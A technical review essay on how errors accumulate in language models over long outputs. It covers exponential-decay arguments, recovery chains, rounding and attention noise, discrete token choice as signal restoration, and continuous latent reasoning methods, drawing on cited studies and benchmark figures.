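Here $\bar q$ is the error rate after a correct history, and $c$ measures how strongly earlier errors raise the later rate. With $\bar q$ at 0.1% and $c$ at 0.02, the error rate reaches about 0.7% by step 100. The paper presents this as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit either number to data. In this model too, a chain of $n$ steps has no errors with probability $(1-\bar q)^n$, regardless of $c$.

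*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with only one right output. The share of fully correct sequences departed from simple exponential decay, and the paper fits the results with an error rate that can grow with length. It infers that earlier steps affect later ones, which may be true. But earlier mistakes can't explain why the share of fully correct sequences falls faster than exponentially, because those sequences contain no mistakes. Length itself, or the burden of keeping track of many correct steps, must raise the error rate.

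### When the system can recover

Miranda's alternative is a chain with two states, on course and off course, and a chance of returning from the second to the first. Let $e$ be the probability of leaving the correct course at a given step and $r$ the probability of returning to it. If $x_t$ is the chance of being on course after $t$ steps, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t).$$

The system either was on course and stayed there, or was off course and returned. In the long run, departures and returns balance, and the chance of being on course settles at

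$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

If the system has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and a 20% chance of returning, it spends $0.20/0.21$, or about 95%, of its steps on course in the long run. An average stretch on course lasts 100 steps and an average stretch off course lasts 5, so the system is on course for 100 of every 105 steps. If it starts in a correct state, its probability of being on course falls close to 95% within about ten steps.

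| Steps | No error so far | On course at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

How often the system is on course now depends heavily on $r$, the chance of returning. If $r$ is 1%, the system is on course half the time, and if $r$ is 0.1%, only 9% of the time.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues had derived the same limit three years earlier, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), and reached a pessimistic conclusion. They studied tasks in which a model must combine many small results: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4, then a leading model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time.

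To find where these calculations failed, they drew each one as a graph, with every intermediate value linked to the values that produced it. They then separated local errors, where the model does a step wrongly on correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it does a step correctly on wrong inputs. Almost all the early values were fully correct, but the share of fully correct values fell steeply towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which is direct evidence for the worry behind the analog comparison, that early mistakes carry through into later steps.

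The graphs also contained correct values that came from incorrect calculations. In one test of four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since the models had probably seen many of the products during training. They call these cases "restoration errors". The final answer depended less on the written working than it appeared to, so this was not signal restoration in the engineering sense.

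In their mathematical argument, a model that receives a wrong intermediate value can recover the right next one only by luck. If a step has ten possible outputs and errors spread evenly over them, $r$ is about a tenth of $e$, and the chance of being on course falls towards 9%. With a thousand possible outputs, it falls towards 0.1%. This reasonably describes a model that multiplies long numbers without rechecking its earlier steps.

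A system that can notice a mistake and return to an earlier point has a much higher $r$. Miranda's main example is a model that works with a verifier such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When Lean rejects an invalid step, the model tries again. Miranda proposes testing whether the two-state chain fits such a system's success rates at different lengths better than $(1-e)^n$ does. If it does, the formula would be no reason to abandon autoregressive models altogether, and the useful comparison would be between those with and without a verifier.

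Models can sometimes recover without a separate checker. In the forum debate, one participant pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise with length. Another replied that long generated texts would still drift away from human writing. By this participant's calculation, the ratio of the probability that human writers would produce a typical generated text to the probability that they would produce a typical human text of the same length shrinks as $e^{-n\tau}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ measures the mismatch per token.

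The original poster replied that an improbable text can still make sense. That seems right, since two competent writers would almost never write the same page. The remaining concern is whether a model behaves well in situations its training text rarely covered, which can't be determined from the probability of the text alone.

### Right at the end or right all the way

A system that is on course 95% of the time can still have almost no chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. The task determines whether time on course or the chance of an error-free run matters. A programmer who tries six explanations for a bug and discards five has succeeded if the final repair works. The same is true of searching for a document or a proof. Every line of the finished proof must be correct, but the failed attempts don't have to appear in it. A system that makes mistakes along the way can still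 produce a correct result if it can find and delete them before delivery.

Deletion doesn't help when each step takes effect immediately. An agent that sends payments, emails customers or erases files must get every such action right, because a later correct action doesn't undo an earlier wrong one. A running total is an intermediate case, since it stays wrong even if every later addition is correct, but someone can still go back and correct the bad entry.

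Many tasks involve both repairable and permanent errors. Suppose the system errs at 1% of steps and can repair 95% of those errors. The other 5% are permanent, so permanent errors occur at 0.05% of all steps. These errors alone still make the chance of success fall exponentially, reaching half after about 1,400 steps. That is about twenty times as many steps as the system would manage without repair.

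### What imitation learning adds

Researchers who train machines to copy experts encountered this problem before chatbots existed. In behavior cloning, a learner studies recordings of an expert and predicts what the expert would do in each situation. The recordings show few of the situations that the learner reaches through its own mistakes, so it may not know how to recover from them. The basic training of a language model is similar, with human writers as the experts.

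Here the usual measure is the number of bad steps, which differs from both the chance of a flawless chain and the chance of being right at the end. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. In a task of $H$ steps, a learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If it is lost from then on, it loses all $H-t+1$ remaining steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected loss of

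$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \approx \frac{eH^2}{2}$$

as long as $eH$ is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, the learner loses about 5 steps out of 100 and about 19 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic bound of this kind in 2010. As *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) recounts, this bound is tight even for problems with only three states, so a better proof can't improve it in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* adds that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can query the expert during training.

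*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* re-examines the bound for learners trained with logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner for giving a low probability to the expert's choice. Language models are normally trained this way. The paper shows that performance loss can grow only linearly with length under further assumptions, namely that a deterministic expert follows the same rule at every step and that the learner can represent that rule. The quadratic bound is a worst case and doesn't hold for every system that learns by imitation.

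Recovery also changes how the loss grows with length. In the two-state model with $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 20%, each departure lasts five steps on average, so the expected loss is roughly 5 steps per 100 at any length. A learner with the same error rate that could not recover would lose about 37 of the first 100 steps.

One way to teach recovery is to show the learner what to do after a mistake. A supporter of LeCun in the forum debate doubted that this could work for language, because it would take a collection of model mistakes and human corrections many times larger than the internet. But people don't have to write all the corrections in advance. Sinha and colleagues point to reinforcement learning as a way to train a model on its own outputs, including those in which it has to correct an earlier mistake, by rewarding it for successful results.

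How far a mistake reaches also depends on the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes each task by a table of how strongly every position in the output depends on every other. The accumulated error has an upper bound when only nearby positions depend on one another, but a lower bound when distant positions are closely linked, so some error is unavoidable in the second case. Majumdar places code in the short-range group and free-form writing in the long-range group, which is debatable, since a wrong definition at the top of a program can break a function thousands of lines later. Majumdar also proves that occasional checks reduce the accumulated error, but assumes a perfect verifier that both finds and corrects mistakes.

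## Where errors arise inside a language model

The formulas for chains take the error rate as given. Apart from facts a model has learned wrongly, the errors have three main sources: chips round the numbers they calculate with, attention gives some weight to irrelevant text, and the decoding rule may draw an unlikely token at random. The reason to expect more errors as a text gets longer is clearest for attention.

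### Rounding on the chip

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention with layers that process each position separately. For $L$ identical layers, the bound on rounding errors that Budzinskiy and colleagues derived grows as

$$(1+4\sqrt{d}\,s\,\kappa)^L,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The other two quantities describe the matrices that attention uses to compare positions: $s$ measures their size, and $\kappa$, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly they stretch vectors that point in different directions. With $d = 20$ and $s = \kappa = 1$, each layer multiplies the bound by about 19, so 40 layers multiply it by about $10^{51}$.

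Budzinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that this bound greatly overestimates the growth per layer. They also simulated small transformers with random weights, vectors of 20 numbers and up to 40 layers. The average rounding error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median error was orders of magnitude smaller because a few runs with very large errors dominated the average. These networks were untrained, so the simulation shows how errors can grow in this architecture but not how much they grow in a working chatbot.

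Attention is sensitive to rounding because it turns scores into weights with the exponential function. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so rounding can change a score of about 50 by up to 0.125. If rounding raises a score by that much, the position's weight rises by about 13% relative to the others. Budzinskiy and colleagues recommend calculating attention scores and weights in higher precision. Errors can grow exponentially across layers, but this growth doesn't continue from token to token because the number of layers doesn't increase with the length of the text.

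Rounding changes the text only if it changes which token the program picks. Before the model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. Suppose the digit 7 has a logit of 12 and the digit 9 has a logit of 8. The 7 will still have the higher logit as long as rounding moves each one by less than 2. Mohsenvand (2026) proves in *Sketchpad* that, in general, a lead of more than $2\tau$ is safe if no logit moves by more than $\tau$, so the lead works like the noise margin of a logic gate.

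Mohsenvand measured these leads in a small model trained to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic one column at a time, checking all 2,446 inputs the model can receive. The right token's smallest lead was 3.96 in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.02 in 16-bit arithmetic on a laptop. In the 16-bit version, the right token therefore stays ahead as long as every logit moves by less than 1.51. Processing several inputs together, which alters the rounding, moved no logit by more than 1.09 in the batches tested. Four-bit rounding had a far larger effect, turning some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9 in an earlier version of the model.

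This helps to explain why networks can work well with numbers too coarse for many scientific calculations. A language model can tolerate inaccurate numbers as long as the right token keeps its lead, whereas a simulation of a planet's orbit needs the numbers themselves to stay accurate. But Mohsenvand trained the model specifically to have large leads, and an ordinary chatbot may have very small ones. When "large" and "big" are nearly tied, it hardly matters if rounding changes which one leads, but a near tie between two digits is more serious.

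### Random draws

Even when the right token's lead is too large for rounding to erase, the decoding rule may still select a wrong token. If only two tokens are plausible and the right one leads by 3.02, a random draw picks the wrong one nearly 5% of the time. With a lead of 10, this happens about once in 22,000 draws.

Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the effective lead, which cuts the error rate in the first example from nearly 5% to about 0.2%. At temperature zero the program always picks the top token, so developers can remove this source of error in tasks with a single right answer. Any mistakes that remain come from the logits.

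### Attention to irrelevant text

Each step of long addition needs only one digit from each number and a carry, but attention always leaves a little weight on everything else, and these small weights add up. Suppose one token is relevant and each irrelevant token receives a thousandth of its weight. Then 100 irrelevant tokens take about 9% of the total weight, and 1,000 take half.

*A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, ICML 2026) bases a theory of mistakes on this effect. The theory is limited to tasks that use only a small set of tokens, such as digits. It compares an ideal transformer, which always gets the task right, with an "effective" transformer, a simplified stand-in that reproduces the real language model's outputs for a given prompt. The main assumption is that the two have the same structure but slightly different parameters.

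Because of these differences, the effective model's final vector differs slightly from the ideal one at each step, and this difference is called the error vector. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the model outputs a wrong token when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They look at the largest error vector that occurs while the model writes its answer, since the whole answer is right if that vector's length stays below $\tau$. They don't treat each token as a separate chance to fail, because the model uses the same parameters throughout, and if it misrepresents an early digit, that digit can disturb every later step.

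The accuracy formula needs two more assumptions. The largest error vector has $q$ independent components, each following a bell curve with mean zero and variance $v$. The standard deviation of each component grows in proportion to the length of the task, $c$, so that $v = \sigma^2c^2$ for some constant $\sigma$. The answer is right if the sum of the squared components is below $\tau^2$, which has probability

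$$a = P\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2c^2}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the regularised incomplete gamma function,

$$P(s,x) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(s)}\int_0^x t^{s-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Raju and Netrapalli then define $r = q\sigma^2/\tau^2$ and obtain

$$a = P\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right).$$

The length $c$ counts whatever makes the task longer, such as digits, list items or moves. The average squared length of the error vector is $rc^2\tau^2$, where $r$ is the noise rate and $\tau$ is the threshold. A typical error therefore reaches the threshold when $c = 1/\sqrt{r}$. Raju and Netrapalli interpret $q$ as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

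With $q = 2$ the formula becomes

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The table compares this curve, for $r = 0.0001$, with a constant error rate per step that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Error that grows with length | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

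Accuracy stays near 100% while a typical error is well below the threshold, then drops quickly. In this example, a test of 200 problems of length 30 would almost certainly show no mistakes, although the same model fails on 78% of problems of length 200.

At very long lengths, the curve falls more slowly than exponential decay. With $q = 2$, doubling the length cuts accuracy to about a quarter. More generally, if the error grows as $c^\alpha$, accuracy eventually falls as $c^{-\alpha q}$. The paper's main text gives the exponent as $-2\alpha q$, but the formula and the expansion in its appendix both give $-\alpha q$.

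### Testing the formula

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since surpassed all three. The models could reason in writing before answering. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a long series of multiplications and additions to a number, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the highest sum, listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, adding decimal numbers with and without a prescribed method, adding binary numbers, and multiplying 7,869 by a longer number.

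The formula closely matched the measured accuracy in most cases. Its fitted noise rates give the length at which a typical error reaches the threshold. At that length, accuracy in the cases below has fallen to between about 55% and 68%.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeated multiplication and addition (steps) | 102 | 45 | 132 |
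| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Binary addition (digits) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplication by 7,869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain decimal addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths, so no single effective model could describe it. To check, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed every step: split the numbers into digits, reverse both lists, pair and add the digits, carry, and reverse the result. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula. This supports their explanation but doesn't show which methods Pro used without the prompt.

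They also tried to reduce errors by making digits easier for attention to tell apart. The new prompt told the model to turn each number into a polynomial, with the digit in the $k$-th place attached to $x^k$, so that 365 becomes $3x^2 + 6x + 5$, and then to multiply the polynomials. For Flash, the length at which a typical error reaches the threshold rose from about 7 digits to about 16, longer than Pro's with the ordinary prompt. Tagging the digits this way may well have helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of two other changes. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication and told the model to check its conversions carefully.

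### What a good fit shows about the cause

The fits are good evidence that accuracy on these tasks doesn't follow $(1-e)^n$ with a constant $e$. Raju and Netrapalli report that such a curve fits their data poorly. The evidence that stray attention is responsible is weaker, because they measured only whether answers were right, not attention inside the models.

The data don't establish how fast the error grows. If stray contributions from different tokens were independent, the total would grow with the square root of the length, like noise in an unrestored signal. If they all pushed in the same direction, the total would grow in proportion to the length. The second case is plausible for long numbers, because the same ten digits keep recurring and the model may mishandle each one in the same way every time. Raju and Netrapalli found that both versions fit about equally well, but they preferred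 proportional growth because it gave more believable values of $q$. In repeated multiplication and addition, for example, each result is a whole number from −9 to 9, so there are at most 19 possibilities. For Flash, square-root growth gives $q = 53$, while proportional growth gives about 14.

That interpretation of $q$ is hard to reconcile with other results. A binary digit has only one wrong alternative, yet the fitted values of $q$ for binary addition range from about 5 to 9.5. For Pro's addition with the prescribed method, $q$ is 0.56, which is less than one wrong token. The models' written reasoning might introduce other alternatives in the binary case, but it's safer to treat $q$ as a number that sets the curve's shape.

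Proportional growth also can't continue forever, because attention weights add up to 1 and irrelevant text can take at most all of the weight. A direct test would record the attention weights in an open model and check whether answers go wrong when irrelevant digits receive more weight.

### Misaligned digits and missed carries

Wrong answers can give more direct clues to their cause. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

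In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by one or more places, which can make nearly the whole answer wrong. Most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software splits digits into groups of three, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end, which may make the numbers harder to line up. This grouping can't explain the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to read digits one at a time.

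The other common mistake is getting a carry wrong when a column's sum is close to 10. In 42 + 37, the right-hand column adds up to 9, but a model may carry anyway and write 8 instead of 7 in the tens place. In 43 + 37, the column adds up to 10, and a model may fail to carry. Errors were much rarer when a column's sum was further from this boundary, as one would expect if the model estimates each sum and carries when the estimate reaches 10. Of all the errors in these tests, these look most like the errors of an analog signal near its threshold.

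However, these errors don't seem to build up along the number. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were close to those expected if each close carry had the same independent chance $p$ of going wrong, so LeCun's formula describes these errors fairly well, with close carries as the steps. The match was best for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, while several others made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

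This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one growing disturbance affects a whole answer, but the two sets of experiments differ in important ways. Raju and Netrapalli let the models reason in writing first. Bie and colleagues tested independence on problems of similar length, so $p$ could still rise as numbers get longer. Repeating their test at several lengths would show whether it does.

### Newer models and longer numbers

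The models available in late 2026 can add much longer numbers. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The table shows how many sums the four best models got right. These four also got all 120 products right.

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
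| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |

Many of the failures at 1,000 digits came from models running out of tokens, not from wrong sums. Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of 32,768 tokens on eight of these problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on seventeen. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the limit, but gave seven wrong answers between them, each with 1 to 637 incorrect digits. A missed carry could explain an answer with one wrong digit, and a misalignment might explain one with hundreds, but Mohsenvand didn't classify the errors.

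These results don't test Raju and Netrapalli's formula. Seven wrong answers are too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a plateau followed by a sharp drop, and the models may have used different methods at different lengths.

A perfect score at shorter lengths doesn't guarantee that a model will keep working at longer ones. Mohsenvand proves this with an artificial model that keeps track of which of two states a system is in. It looks up the right answer correctly, but also has an attention component that pushes towards the wrong state. If the context contains $n$ tokens and $k$ of them report events, the push is

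$$\frac{4Rk}{S+n},$$

where $R$ is the right answer's lead without the push. The constant $S$ depends on how strongly the component attends to a neutral token at the start of the text, which absorbs most of its attention when the context is short.

If the longest test has 100 tokens, Mohsenvand's construction sets $S$ to 305. If half the tokens report events, the push cancels about 49% of the lead at 100 tokens, so the model still answers correctly. Beyond 305 tokens, the push exceeds the lead and the model answers wrongly. A longer test would reveal this model's failure, but a larger $S$ would produce another model that passes the longer test and fails later. If each step can draw on the whole earlier text, the proof rules out certifying a model for texts of every length by testing a finite number of them. It doesn't show that real models contain a component that produces such a push.

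## What choosing a discrete token corrects and what it leaves wrong

The best reason to doubt that a language model is analog is that it rounds its output after each pass. The decoding rule picks one token from a fixed vocabulary, and the next pass looks up that token's vector in a fixed table. A disturbance too small to change which token is picked therefore doesn't reach the new input, much as a small voltage error doesn't get past a logic gate.

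### Tokens as signal restoration

The right token's lead in logits acts as a noise margin. Suppose the next digit of a sum should be 8, and its logit is 2 higher than the logit for 7. A disturbance that cuts this lead to 0.5 doesn't change the text, as long as the program always picks the top token. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) calls such disturbances "sub-decisional" and proves that they never change the written text. This is nearly true by definition, because the term means that the disturbance leaves the top token unchanged.

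Zou and colleagues also relate the noise margin to the model's confidence. If the top token has probability $p$, no other token can have more than $1-p$, so the top token's lead is at least

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At 99% confidence the lead is at least 4.6, but at 60% it may be as small as 0.4.

*A model of errors in transformers* describes choosing a token as a form of error correction and uses this to explain why models get short tasks perfectly right. In Raju and Netrapalli's theory, an answer is wrong only when the error vector crosses a threshold, which almost never happens on short tasks. Their data fit the theory, but they didn't test a model that doesn't choose discrete tokens.

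Accuracy still falls on longer tasks because rounding doesn't remove the source of the disturbance. Noise is about the same at every stage of a well-designed circuit, but in a language model it may increase as the text grows.

Choosing a token also leaves some errors in place, because it doesn't round the vectors that the model computed at earlier positions, which attention can still read. But information that travels this way moves up at least one layer each time, so in a 40-layer model it can pass through at most 40 layers. Any longer chain of influence has to go through the written tokens.

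Tomar compares this to speech. Listeners match each sound to a known word before going on to the next, so small differences in pronunciation don't pile up. To imitate a continuous model, Tomar trained a language model with 50 million parameters on text in which interchangeable duplicates randomly replaced some tokens. Its predictions got steadily worse as the number of duplicates rose. They improved when Tomar imitated rounding by counting every duplicate of the right token as correct.

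Part of this result comes from how the loss is calculated. If every token has two equally likely versions, even a perfect model must split its probability between them, which raises the standard loss by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Counting both versions as correct removes exactly that increase. The experiment also scored one prediction at a time, so it doesn't show how errors grow when a model reads its own output. The reasoning that applies to logic gates is better support for rounding, but it covers only disturbances smaller than the margin.

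### A wrong carry

Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38, then add 26, then multiply by 3. The correct results are 85, 111 and 333. In the first sum, 7 and 8 make 15, so the model must carry 1 and write 8 in the tens place. This time the disturbance is 2.5, which exceeds the digit 8's lead of 2 and puts the digit 7 ahead by 0.5, so the model writes 75. It then correctly adds 26 to get 101 and multiplies by 3 to get 303.

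Nothing in the token 7 shows that the model nearly chose 8. Later rounding keeps the 75 from drifting in either direction, so the error stays. The model does the last two steps correctly, but the answer is still off by 30 because of that one mistake.

A model can therefore get most tokens right and still produce nothing usable. In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a small model to write mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. The model predicted 96% of tokens correctly on held-out examples, but Lean accepted none of its proofs for 218 test problems. A proof fails if any essential number in it is wrong, and these proofs contained about 15 such numbers on average. If the model got each number right 80% of the time and errors were independent, at most about 3.5% of 15-number proofs would pass.

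Discrete diffusion models start with blanks and can fill them in any order, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) explains that standard versions don't revisit a position once they have filled it, so a wrong token persists. Their training also usually includes only blanks and correct tokens, so they get no practice at recovering from mistakes.

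### Errors of signal and errors of meaning

Choosing a token corrects small errors of signal, which are disturbances in the numbers behind an intended token. It can't correct errors of meaning, which are well-formed text with the wrong meaning. The missed carry starts as an error of signal and becomes an error of meaning when the model writes 7.

An error of meaning can also arise when every token has a comfortable lead. Imagine an agent that builds a returns page for an online shop:

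1. The shop's policy says, "Refund any item returned within 30 days of delivery."
2. The agent's summary says, "Customers have 30 days to return an item."
3. Its plan says, "Accept returns up to 30 days after the order date."
4. Its code compares the return date with the order date.

If a parcel takes a week to arrive and the customer returns it 25 days later, the code refuses the refund on day 32, although the policy allows it. Every sentence leading to the code was grammatical and sounded reasonable, but the summary left out when the 30 days begin, and the plan used the wrong start date.

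A gate can restore a voltage because engineers chose the allowed values in advance and left wide gaps between them. English has no such gaps around the intended meaning, since "30 days of delivery" and "30 days of ordering" are equally valid phrases. A chain of paraphrases therefore resembles an analog telephone line, where a repeater has no way to separate distortion from the signal. Unlike the repeater, the agent can go back to the original policy before writing the code, provided its context still contains the policy and not only the summary.

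### Reasoning without the rounding

If rounding protects exact calculations, a model that skips it should do worse on them. Researchers can test this with models that reason in continuous vectors. An ordinary model usually works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative called Coconut, which feeds the model's final vector back as the next input without choosing a token. After several such steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

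Training a model to reason in vectors is harder than training it to reason in writing, because nobody knows what the intermediate vectors should be. Coconut starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors a few at a time. Zou and colleagues reproduce Coconut's original results, which come from the small model GPT-2. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and ProsQA tests whether the model can follow a chain of statements to the right conclusion.

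| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer with no steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Zou and colleagues blame the weaker arithmetic on noise that no token choice removes. In their analysis, each step can stretch an existing error by at most a factor $L$ and adds new random noise with an average squared size of $s^2$. After $M$ steps, the average squared error is

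$$\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\,s^2.$$

They present this as an exact value, but it is an upper limit, because $L$ is the most a step can stretch an error. The table gives the limit as a multiple of $s^2$.

| Stretching factor | 1 step | 6 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 10 | about 66,000 |

A continuous chain therefore doesn't have to drift without limit. If each step shrinks existing errors, the total levels off, much as a driver's steering keeps a car near the middle of the lane. The amount of drift depends on how strongly a trained model stretches or shrinks the errors that affect its answer, which the formula can't determine.

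They also added random noise to GPT-2 as it worked on GSM8K. When the model wrote out its steps, accuracy stayed flat at low noise and then dropped sharply, as expected of a system with a noise margin. With six Coconut steps, accuracy began to fall as soon as noise was added. This is good evidence that tokens filter out small disturbances. It doesn't show that random noise causes Coconut's ordinary mistakes, because a digital chip adds hardly any. Imperfect training is a more likely source of error, and it can push the vectors in the same wrong direction every time.

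Coconut's high score on ProsQA is also less informative than it looks. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) varied the number of continuous steps in several such methods. More steps generally raised accuracy on GSM8K, but on ProsQA most methods did about as well with no steps, which suggests that they had found a shortcut. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found that altering Coconut's vectors had little effect on its output and that the model relied on accidental patterns in two other datasets. This need not conflict with the noise test on arithmetic, because a vector that contributes little to the answer can withstand noise without any rounding.

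Newer methods have narrowed the gap in arithmetic. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), no earlier continuous method matched written reasoning in mathematics for models above a billion parameters, and the gap widened as models grew. The paper's method, LOTUS, refines many vectors in parallel by running them through the model repeatedly. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it matches written reasoning on GSM8K, and its thinking phase is 2.5 times faster. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) also reports similar accuracy for the two approaches on most combinations of model and dataset when each gets one attempt per problem. Skipping the rounding therefore doesn't necessarily make short calculations less accurate.

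### Continuous reasoning over longer chains

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied longer calculations in a tiny transformer using CODI, which trains continuous steps to imitate the internal state of a model that writes its steps out. The transformer had to multiply a running value by a new number, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat. With two or three repetitions, Liang and Pan could find the intermediate results in the model's six vectors. With four to 31 repetitions, they could reliably find only the last one or two.

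The model often didn't need the earlier results because this task discards information. For example, 7 and 12 both leave a remainder of 20 when multiplied by 10 and divided by 50, so later steps don't depend on which of the two it was. When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result disappeared. Because 41 is prime, no multiplication in the task merges two values, and the model has to keep track of every difference. The failure fits the view that continuous states are bad at long exact calculations, but it doesn't show that noise built up from step to step, because the model largely failed to learn this version of the task.

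*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found a similar loss in arithmetic problems that GPT-2 had answered correctly. With Coconut, the correct working was visible in the vectors for 99% of two-step problems but 38% of five-step ones. With CODI, the share fell from 85% to 20%. Since all these answers were right, the figures measure how hard the working is to find, not how accuracy changes with length.

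Models that reason in writing can also fail on chains longer than those they trained on. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares written reasoning with a method that generates short written thoughts while reading the question, then turns them into vectors and adds these to the next part of the input. The models tracked a coin through a series of flips in one task and several changing variables in the other. All of them were perfect at the lengths they had trained on. The table shows their accuracy on sequences from the longest training length to 100 updates.

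| Task and method | Trained on up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, written steps | 12% | 38% | 64% |
| Coin, Thinking States | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Variables, written steps | 7% | 35% | 88% |
| Variables, Thinking States | 34% | 87% | 98% |

Both methods choose discrete tokens, so rounding can't explain the difference in their results. Guessing heads or tails would be right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 12% points to a systematic failure with unfamiliar lengths.

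In an experiment in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that purely continuous reasoning did better than written reasoning. They trained four-layer models to find which of two points in a network can be reached from a starting point. The training problems needed 3 to 6 links and the test problems 7 to 12. Two continuous versions were the most accurate on the longer problems. The version that wrote out its path did well at the training lengths but was the least accurate on the longer problems. It had learned to choose its first link partly by counting the links into and out of each option.

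The experiment shows that a continuous model can learn a better search method, but not that it can keep a long chain of vectors accurate. The continuous models always used six vectors, however long the path was, and could follow several links in one step, while the written path grew with the problem. Continuous chains could therefore still lose accuracy with length. To test this, researchers would have to run hundreds of continuous steps on a task that discards nothing and compare the results with the same number of written steps.

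### What a vector can hold and a token can't

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. GPT-2's final vector has 768 numbers, which take up more than 12,000 bits in a 16-bit format, though the model can use far less than that. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that choosing a word discards the other plausible next steps that the vector represented. If a model planning a route finds the left and right roads almost equally promising, a written plan has to name one of them, while a vector can in principle represent both until one turns out to be a dead end. Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's success at search to this.

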